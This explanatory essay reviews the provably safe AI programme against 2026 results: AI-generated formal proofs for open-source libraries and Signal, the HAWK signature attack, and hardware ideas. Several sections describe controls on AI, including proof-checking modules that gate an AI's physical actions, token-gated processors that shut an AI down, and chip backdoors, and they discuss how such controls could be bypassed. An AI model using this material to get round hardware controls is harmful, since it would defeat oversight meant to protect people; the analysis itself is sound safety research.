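The largest trial on ordinary software came in October 2026, when Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem.

The project started with existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for bugs by feeding huge numbers of generated inputs to small test programs, each of which calls part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes (more than 2^500,000,000 inputs). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*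 (2026) counts 239 entry points. The guarantees hold within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof language, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of errors that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof applies only to the repaired version, so users of the old version are still exposed.

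The usual comparison is with seL4, an operating-system kernel whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Claude produced 900 times as many lines, but they establish much less about each program. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does what its specification requires in every situation. The library proofs only rule out crashes, so a decompression library could pass even if it always returned the wrong file. They also don't cover functions that the test programs never call, or programs that run several threads at once. Claude proved the stronger kind of property in at least one case, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

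Proving compiled code correct removes the need to trust the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. A compiler bug can make a program misbehave even when its source code has been proved correct. RISC-V is a fairly simple processor design, while most servers and many personal computers use the more complicated x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that a team of experts, working with AI models, produced a proof covering a complete x86 program running under Linux. People still have to trust the mathematical model of the processor, which does not cover flaws in the physical chip.

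Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the properties they have proved. When verification took years, he argues, researchers staked their reputations on choosing properties that mattered, and reviewers studied the result closely. Even those systems had bugs. AI has made proofs so plentiful that nobody can examine every definition with the same care. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise find that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specification and modelling. Their company sells this expertise, but the library proofs support their finding. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries because the specification "does not crash" fits almost any program. Specifying what a library should compute takes separate work for each library.

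### Vulnerabilities found and vulnerabilities fixed

The "positive scenario" of 2024, in which software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear", has not happened. By mid-November 2026 the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI.

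A recorded vulnerability is one that somebody has found, so the count does not mean that software has become worse. Many of these flaws had existed for years, and finding them is a step towards removing them. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but if it stays there while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

Software flaws are being fixed much more slowly than AI finds them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. Verified replacements would face the same delay, since maintainers have to accept them and users have to install them. The commenter who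 warned in 2024 that people would be the bottleneck was right about this part.

### Translating between formal languages

Project 2 would let programmers use a theorem from one formal language in another. This is hard because the same symbols can have different meanings. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, whereas in Dafny, 3 − 5 = −2. A translator that only copied the symbols would turn the Dafny theorem (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* into a false statement about Lean's natural numbers, because it fails when *b* is larger than *a*.

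If the translated theorem is false, the checker will reject any proof of it. The greater danger is a translation that is true but weaker than the original. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean, and had a second model look for cases where the first had replaced a demanding condition with "true". Of 677 programming problems they translated from Dafny to Verus, 536 passed the checks.

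Theorem went further in February 2026, when it presented a verified translation of all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on program proof, from Rocq to Lean. The translation took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Textbook statements are fairly simple, though, and making all of Lean's mathematics available in Dafny, as Goldhaber and Omohundro wanted, is a much larger job. Proofs about compiled code may make part of their project unnecessary, since programs in many languages compile to the same machine instructions.

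### Signal and HAWK

Project 5 calls for formal models of security and cryptography for verifying existing designs and rebuilding flawed ones. Tegmark said in his talk that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying Signal, which he expected to become the first formally verified messaging app. Google DeepMind has since done a large part of the work. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

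Verifying the code is valuable because a sound design gives little protection if the code contains a mistake. But the Signal app people use is not yet verified. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's code library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains.

Another weakness of cryptographic proofs is that they rest on unproven assumptions, which better checking cannot remove. Nobody knows how to prove outright that a practical encryption or signature scheme is secure, so cryptographers assume that some mathematical problem is hard and prove that breaking the scheme would be at least as hard as solving that problem.

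HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, shows what can go wrong. Léo Ducas and three co-authors introduced it in 2022 and proved, using an idealised model of one component, that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve the "one more short vector problem". In this problem, an attacker receives short vectors from a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and must produce a new short vector.

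HAWK became a candidate for a US standard and survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Claude found the attack in 60 hours of work with one researcher, at a usage cost of about $100,000. If a key should take 2^128 steps to break, halving its strength reduces that to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

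The 2022 proof remains valid after the attack, and a proof checker would still accept every step. Someone who recovers the secret key can forge signatures, and the proof shows that anyone who can forge signatures can solve the short-vector problem. The attack therefore means the problem is easier than the designers had assumed. This is awkward for provably safe AI, because the same progress that makes proofs easier to produce also makes it easier to discover that their assumptions are false. It is better to learn this before a scheme is in use, as happened here.

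### Neural networks

For Project 3, researchers would formally specify the popular methods of statistics and machine learning and prove bounds on their behavior. Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would achieve this with useful bounds, partly because graphics processors can give different results when they repeat a calculation. They add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes to 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 is 1.

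Omohundro answered that a proof can use an interval guaranteed to contain the result, instead of predicting the exact result, and show that nothing in the interval is unsafe. This is also sound overapproximation, and it has the same weakness, which is that the interval may be too wide to be useful. For example, *x* − *x* is always 0, but if *x* lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic treats the two *x*'s as unrelated and gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1].

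In a network with many layers, such errors multiply. For example, a layer that turns the pair (*x*, *y*) into ((*x* − *y*)/√2, (*x* + *y*)/√2) rotates a point by 45 degrees without moving it further from the centre. If *x* and *y* both start in [−1, 1], the true values can never exceed √2, however many of these layers follow. But simple interval arithmetic widens the bound by a factor of √2 at every layer, so after 100 layers the bound is 2^50, or about 10^15.

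Omohundro pointed to known remedies, such as tracking how the quantities depend on each other, or splitting the input range and treating each piece separately. Cutting [0, 1] in half shrinks the bound on *x* − *x* to [−0.5, 0.5]. But a network with 300 inputs would need 2^300 pieces even if each range were cut only once, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A commenter who expected the bounds for a model the size of Llama 3 405B to be meaningless also objected that an adversary who controlled the order of the additions might really be able to push the model into dangerous behaviour. In that case, the safety statement would be false and could not be proved.

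Jason Gross and colleagues took another approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied how very small networks pick the largest of a few numbers, and used what they learned to shorten proofs of the networks' accuracy. The proofs worked, but Dougherty considers the paper "approximately a negative result" for the larger aim. Even on this toy problem, the computation a proof required grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width multiplied it by nearly eight. Dougherty now regards proofs about the learned network itself as "a nonstarter".

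Omohundro concedes that bounding large networks may not be fruitful. He plans to prove things about what the AI produces, such as a program or a control policy, without explaining the AI itself. Gross and one of his co-authors, Rajashree Agrawal, have since worked on the 123-library project, which takes this approach. Its proofs about Claude's output hold even though nobody verified Claude itself.

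That settles the matter for software that people know how to specify. Tegmark hopes to go further, and conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into verified code. The evidence so far doesn't test this, because it consists of parsers, compression and encryption, which programmers could already write.

### The price of requiring proof

The objection that a general rule of "no proof, no action" would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" dates from 2024, when proofs were expensive. It is now much weaker for software that people write once and run millions of times. A company can now use computing time to get a proof for a compression library, and every user benefits.

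However, the verified program may be worse. The tester quoted by The Context found that agents that must verify their work tend to write code that is slower or neglects practical needs missing from the specification. He suspects this is because simple code is easier to prove correct and the models were trained on very little practical verified software. Neither cause looks permanent. Leip points out that proofs about compiled programs can cover hand-optimised machine code, so a verified program does not have to be slow.

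Making proofs easier to produce does not help where nobody can write the specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there is no mathematical formula. Much of the work that companies want from AI, such as advising a customer or planning research, is similarly hard to specify. If the rule covered that work too, a company that obeyed it would have to leave it to people or to a competitor.

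## Proving physical devices and agreements secure

A proof about a program assumes that the computer running it behaves as the proof's model describes. The model includes the rule that a memory cell keeps its value until an instruction writes to it. Real memory chips can break that rule, and then even a program with a correct proof can go wrong.

### Rowhammer

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so often between two refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row flips. By reading only its own memory, the program can change memory that may belong to the operating system. If the flipped bit records whether a user is an administrator, the attacker can gain control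 of the machine.

In a 2024 comment on *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro wrote that denser chips are more vulnerable and that attackers had found ways around the existing fixes. He thought a full solution would probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers could use the model to identify every dangerous memory access pattern, then translate programs into equivalent versions that provably never produce one.

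A cruder model might be enough. Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that no bit flips unless the two rows beside it open at least 10,000 times in total between refreshes. The memory controller counts how often each row opens, and at 4,000 it refreshes the neighbours and restarts the count. Each row is then disturbed at most 8,000 times between refreshes, so no bit flips. The proof is simple arithmetic, but it fails if the disturbance also reaches rows two places away, or if the manufacturer got the 10,000 figure by testing a sample and bits in the next batch flip at 7,000.

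Formal verification of hardware goes back at least to the early 1980s, and Intel funded academic work on it in the 1990s after a division bug in its Pentium processor. Omohundro complains that chip companies have concentrated on digital circuits, where everything is a 0 or a 1. The Rowhammer attack works below that level, through electrical interference between memory cells.

### How a provable contract works

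Tegmark and Omohundro want to put secure hardware between an AI and anything dangerous. Their provable contracts control physical actions and generalise the "smart contract", a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed transactions automatically.

For example, a drone might be required to stay away from airports. The manufacturer seals the rules, a proof checker and a secret cryptographic key inside a module, and builds the motor controller to obey only commands signed with that key. An AI that plans a flight must submit the route with a proof that the route avoids every airport. If the checker accepts the proof, the module signs the command and the drone takes off; otherwise, it stays on the ground.

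Sensors in the module measure changes in temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields. If they detect someone opening or probing the module, it erases the key, a step known as zeroisation, so it can never sign another command. It can also warn other devices on the network.

Parts of this exist. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Apple's Secure Enclave, a section of the chip that stores keys, and to a similar facility from Intel. They want to add a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

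Erasing a key protects secrets well, because an encrypted file is useless without the key, but it is less effective at preventing actions. A motor runs on current from any source, so a thief could replace the module and its controller. To prevent that, the seal would have to enclose the motors too. A graphics processor is a better candidate, since the checker can sit on the same piece of silicon as the circuits it protects.

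Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that zeroisation also gives an attacker an easy way to disable a device. False alarms would disable devices too. If each module wrongly detects tampering once in 10,000 days, a fleet of 100,000 drones loses ten a day. The design therefore suits equipment that is safe when it stops. It is much better suited to a biohazard laboratory, where the authors suggest destroying dangerous material if someone breaks in, than to a power station, which an attacker may want to shut down.

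### From physics to engineering

Engineers need formal models of the physical world to prove anything about such sensors. Project 4 would put each engineering discipline into formal language and ground it in fundamental physics, and Project 7 would start with mechanical engineering.

The usual rule for a steel rod that holds up a weight is that the force divided by the rod's cross-section must stay well below the stress at which the steel deforms permanently. If the force never exceeds 10,000 newtons and the cross-section is at least 100 square millimetres, the stress is at most 100 newtons per square millimetre. Ordinary structural steel withstands about 250, so the rod has a safety factor of 2.5. Lean can check that argument easily, and Omohundro wants the same kind of check for whole bridges. He emphasizes that anyone could then confirm that a design follows the rules without trusting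 the engineer.

One critic replied that engineers wrote those rules for people who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a bridge that obeys every rule and still collapses. The rod's rule, for instance, covers a steady load but not vibration. Omohundro agreed that present engineering rules would not protect against a powerful adversary. He sees formalizing them as a first step towards proofs that also cover attackers.

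A long exchange under Dickson's essay concerned whether physics can support such proofs. Omohundro argued that the fundamental laws governing everyday devices are known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. Omohundro put the limit of well-tested physics at about 10^11 electronvolts per particle, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. On this argument, an attacker would find it extremely hard to exploit unknown physics against a lock or a chip.

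He also denied that a proof has to simulate the device moment by moment. His example was a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, whose position *x* and speed *v* change constantly while the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays the same. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can never exceed *E*, so the mass never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With *k* = 200 newtons per metre and *E* = 1 joule, that is 10 centimetres, for all time. An attacker who can add up to 3 joules raises the limit to 20 centimetres, and the proof still works.

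The main reply was that engineers don't derive their models from the fundamental laws. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, and often take the numbers from experiments. They also build in large margins to suppress effects they can't model well. According to this critic, someone who knew only quantum field theory would have no idea how water freezes under high pressure.

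Another commenter defended Omohundro's view of physics, saying that specialists usually know what each approximation leaves out and can make a more accurate calculation when necessary. The commenter's example was a standard method for calculating the electronic properties of semiconductors from first principles. The method always underestimates the band gap, an important quantity, and researchers knew this for decades without tuning the answer to fit. That is good evidence of honest science, but a proof needs a guaranteed limit on the error, and knowing that an answer is too low does not provide one. The commenter thought the critic was probably right about formal verification.

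Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list bounding these errors as an unsolved challenge. Knowing the fundamental laws of physics helps little, because the difficulty is in using them to predict how a particular piece of steel will behave.

Omohundro's better argument is about design. No method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but programmers can write programs for which the answer is easy to prove. Engineers can likewise choose designs for which rough bounds are enough, with thick parts, wide margins and few interactions. This works when the designer controls the surroundings, but it is harder for something like a ship. After a container ship lost power and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024, Omohundro asked how much it would be worth to have guaranteed protection against such failures. A commenter answered that a model at the level of a circuit diagram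 assumes the power supply never fails, a proof at the level of basic physics is impossible, and no level in between is obviously right. Omohundro conceded that proof can't prevent physical failures, but he wants it to bound how likely they are and how much damage they do.

### Matching the machine to the proof

Dickson's fifth limitation is that even if a proof about a design is perfect, nobody can easily confirm that a physical machine matches that design. Anyone can rerun a proof checker, but the machine's wiring might differ from the design, or someone might have added a back door. A full inspection could mean taking the machine apart down to its smallest components, and giving inspectors that much access creates security risks. Customers using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all.

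Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little at a time until it opens a back door. The capacitor isn't part of the digital design, so the attack can work even if that design is flawless. They propose securing the factory, tracking each chip after it leaves, and designing chips so that available sensors can reliably detect changes.

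Sampling helps against a factory that tampers widely. If 1% of its chips have the capacitor, taking apart 300 at random finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Sampling is almost useless against someone who alters a single chip on its way to a particular customer. Hardware with a sealed key can solve part of the chatbot problem by signing a statement of which program is running, but then the customer has to trust whoever installed the key. The first provably secure factory would also have to rely on machines made in ordinary factories. Dickson's limitation therefore still applies, though sealed hardware and tracking would make cheating harder.

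Project 11 would build tamper-evident sensors, secure memory and units that can show they have computed a result correctly. Several sensors together can be more trustworthy than one. Suppose three thermometers measure the same temperature, an attacker controls at most one, and the others are accurate to within half a degree. The middle reading is then always accurate to within half a degree, because it either comes from an accurate thermometer or lies between two accurate readings. This guarantee fails if the attacker controls two thermometers. It also doesn't protect against someone who warms the air around all three, because they would accurately measure the warmed air rather than the temperature of the room.

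The same problem affects the "provably secure camera system" that *Provably Safe AI* suggests for Project 13. A camera could sign each image to prove that nobody had altered it since, but the signature could not prove that the lens was pointing at a real event instead of a screen.

### Demonstrations and treaties

Project 13's small networks are meant to show policymakers complete systems, secure from the hardware up, that they could adopt after a warning shot. The project's other example is a secure communication network. Google DeepMind's 2026 proof about Signal supplies part of the software for such a network but does not cover the physical phone.

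Progress on hardware looks much slower. Goldhaber expected at least one relevant project combining physical devices and software to begin within about six months of the post's discussion, and later wrote that none had. ARIA also dropped its planned physical demonstrations. The major verification results of 2025 and 2026 concern mathematics and code. Hardware has to be tested physically, for example by building a sensor and drilling into it to see whether it detects the drilling.

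Project 14 covers industry standards and treaties for AI that computer processors would enforce. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the standards to drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy experts before it can sell a medicine.

They also describe simpler controls. A processor could stop working after a set date or outside a permitted area. It could also need a steady supply of digital tokens, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator would issue tokens to approved projects, and if each token lasted an hour, withholding new ones would shut down the AI within an hour.

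Two rival governments could build a treaty on this by making processors that need tokens signed by both to run. If either suspected a violation, it could stop signing. But each government could then switch off the other's AI industry during any dispute, which is a strong reason not to join. The treaty would also not cover older processors or any that a country made in secret.

Omohundro suggested finding secret facilities with a network of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation. Rivals might accept such sensors more readily than ordinary inspectors, because the sensors could reveal a forbidden training run without revealing anything else. He admitted he did not yet understand the dynamics well. He also said that his designs for a lasting peace require all AIs to run under a single proven infrastructure, and that the period before it exists is the riskiest.

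### The unpickable lock

The goal of Project 8 is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", because it requires a specification, a model of physics, a proof and a real object that experts can attack.

In a common door lock, each of several spring-loaded pins has to rise to the right height before the cylinder can turn. With five pins and six heights, there are 6^5 = 7,776 possible keys. A lock picker turns the cylinder slightly and feels how each pin responds. If the picker can solve the pins one at a time, there are only 5 × 6 = 30 positions to test. A "bump key" is quicker still and takes no skill. Its cuts are filed right down, and tapping it with a mallet makes the pins jump so that the lock opens.

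Omohundro proposes separating the part of a lock that reads the key from the part that checks it. For example, the key could set five sliders. Turning the handle would close the keyhole and carry the sliders to a hidden mechanism that moves the bolt only if all five are right. The attacker could never touch the parts that hold the correct pattern, and would learn only whether the lock had opened. With nothing to feel, the attacker would again face all 7,776 possibilities.

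A machine that takes ten seconds per key could still try every key in under 22 hours. Ten sliders would raise the number of keys to about 60 million and the time to 19 years. The designer therefore has to decide whether trying every key counts as picking.

Other commenters raised more cases that test the definition of picking. One asked about an electronic key with pressure sensors and cuts of adjustable depth, which Omohundro would want the lock to resist. Another thought an unusual mechanical device should probably count as picking, but not a robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. A third argued that defining picking is a large part of the task, so it made no sense to settle the definition before betting, and that an arbiter could judge later whether the definition in the proof was adequate.

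Hatfield-Dodds had offered to bet that nobody would attempt the lock, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or under picking. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design, if the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist.
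- If a lock passes that stage, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if someone succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys that all resist picking, and the attackers must be able to study it in advance.

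Goldhaber questioned the demand for three locks, arguing that even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock people can make only once isn't practical, and that a contest needs spares in case somebody bends a part. The arbiter they chose, LessWrong user Raemon, planned to defer to a vote of the team that runs the site.

Ignoring the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning, *p*, is 1/11, or about 9%, the solution to 10,000*p* = 1,000(1 − *p*). He later put his chance below 10% but did not concede because he was unsure how much of the work AI alone might do. In July 2026 the discussion showed no settlement, and the first deadline is 31 December.

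If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build a provably unpickable lock, the result will be better evidence about interest and funding than about whether such a lock is possible. It would still count against the strategy, which depends on people building such devices. A win for Goldhaber would be stronger evidence, but human experts failing to pick the lock for a year would not show that a far more capable AI must fail too. To conclude that, people would have to rely on the proof and its model of the lock.

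### Voting, markets and binding agreements

Omohundro wants to formalize social mechanisms including quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on one issue costs *n*² credits. Voters can cast more votes on issues they feel strongly about, but each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on a single issue or five votes on each of four issues.

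A programmer could easily specify that rule and prove that a voting machine follows it. But someone who registers under four names and gives each 25 credits can cast 20 votes on one issue instead of ten. The machine would still count those votes correctly, so the proof would not prevent this. The system also has to establish that each account belongs to a different person and that nobody has bought or coerced their votes. Proof would help with the flaws that hackers found in voting machines at a 2024 conference, which Omohundro cited as evidence that the basic machinery needs work.

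Tegmark and Omohundro are more ambitious about contracts, and think networks of provable contracts could "completely eliminate social dilemmas", situations in which everyone does worse because each person follows their own interest. Suppose two fishing companies earn $3 million each if both limit their catch and $1 million each if neither does. If only one limits its catch, it earns nothing and the other earns $4 million. Whatever the other does, each company earns more by overfishing, so both end up with $1 million. If it were provable that their boats couldn't exceed an agreed catch, both could safely sign a contract and earn $3 million each.

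The same hardware would also enforce a cartel. Two companies that agree to raise prices are each tempted to undercut the other, and making that impossible would harm their customers. Tegmark and Omohundro want contracts to make each participant bear the costs it imposes on others, but somebody has to decide what those costs are. They also propose "meta-contracts", rules for making and changing other contracts, with basic human values perhaps written in at the highest level.

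The objection about definitions applies most strongly there. The commenter with experience in cryptography doubted that present philosophy could support a formal account of human values. The commenter granted that starting with voting and markets was more feasible, but said it left out threats such as AI-designed bioweapons. Omohundro called it only a first stage, but one that the more advanced agreements depend on. Even so, success at the first stage would not show that the later ones are possible.

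### Replacing what already exists

The estimate of a 5-to-10-year Manhattan Project now looks more realistic for software than for hardware. AIs do most of the work on proofs, as Omohundro expected. He said programmers would not have to learn formal verification, only to realise its importance and get AIs to do it. Physical equipment is still slow to replace. If locks last 20 years and people replace them at a steady rate, three quarters of doors will still have an old lock five years after all new locks become secure.

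Omohundro cited how quickly technology companies were building data centres as a sign of how fast people can act. But those companies were adding equipment they expected to profit from, which is easier than persuading owners to replace equipment that works. The building boom does suggest that AI processors are the best place to start, because a few companies buy them in huge numbers and keep ordering new ones. A secure design could reach a large share of the world's AI computing long before secure locks reached most front doors, if someone can first build the processor and prove it secure.
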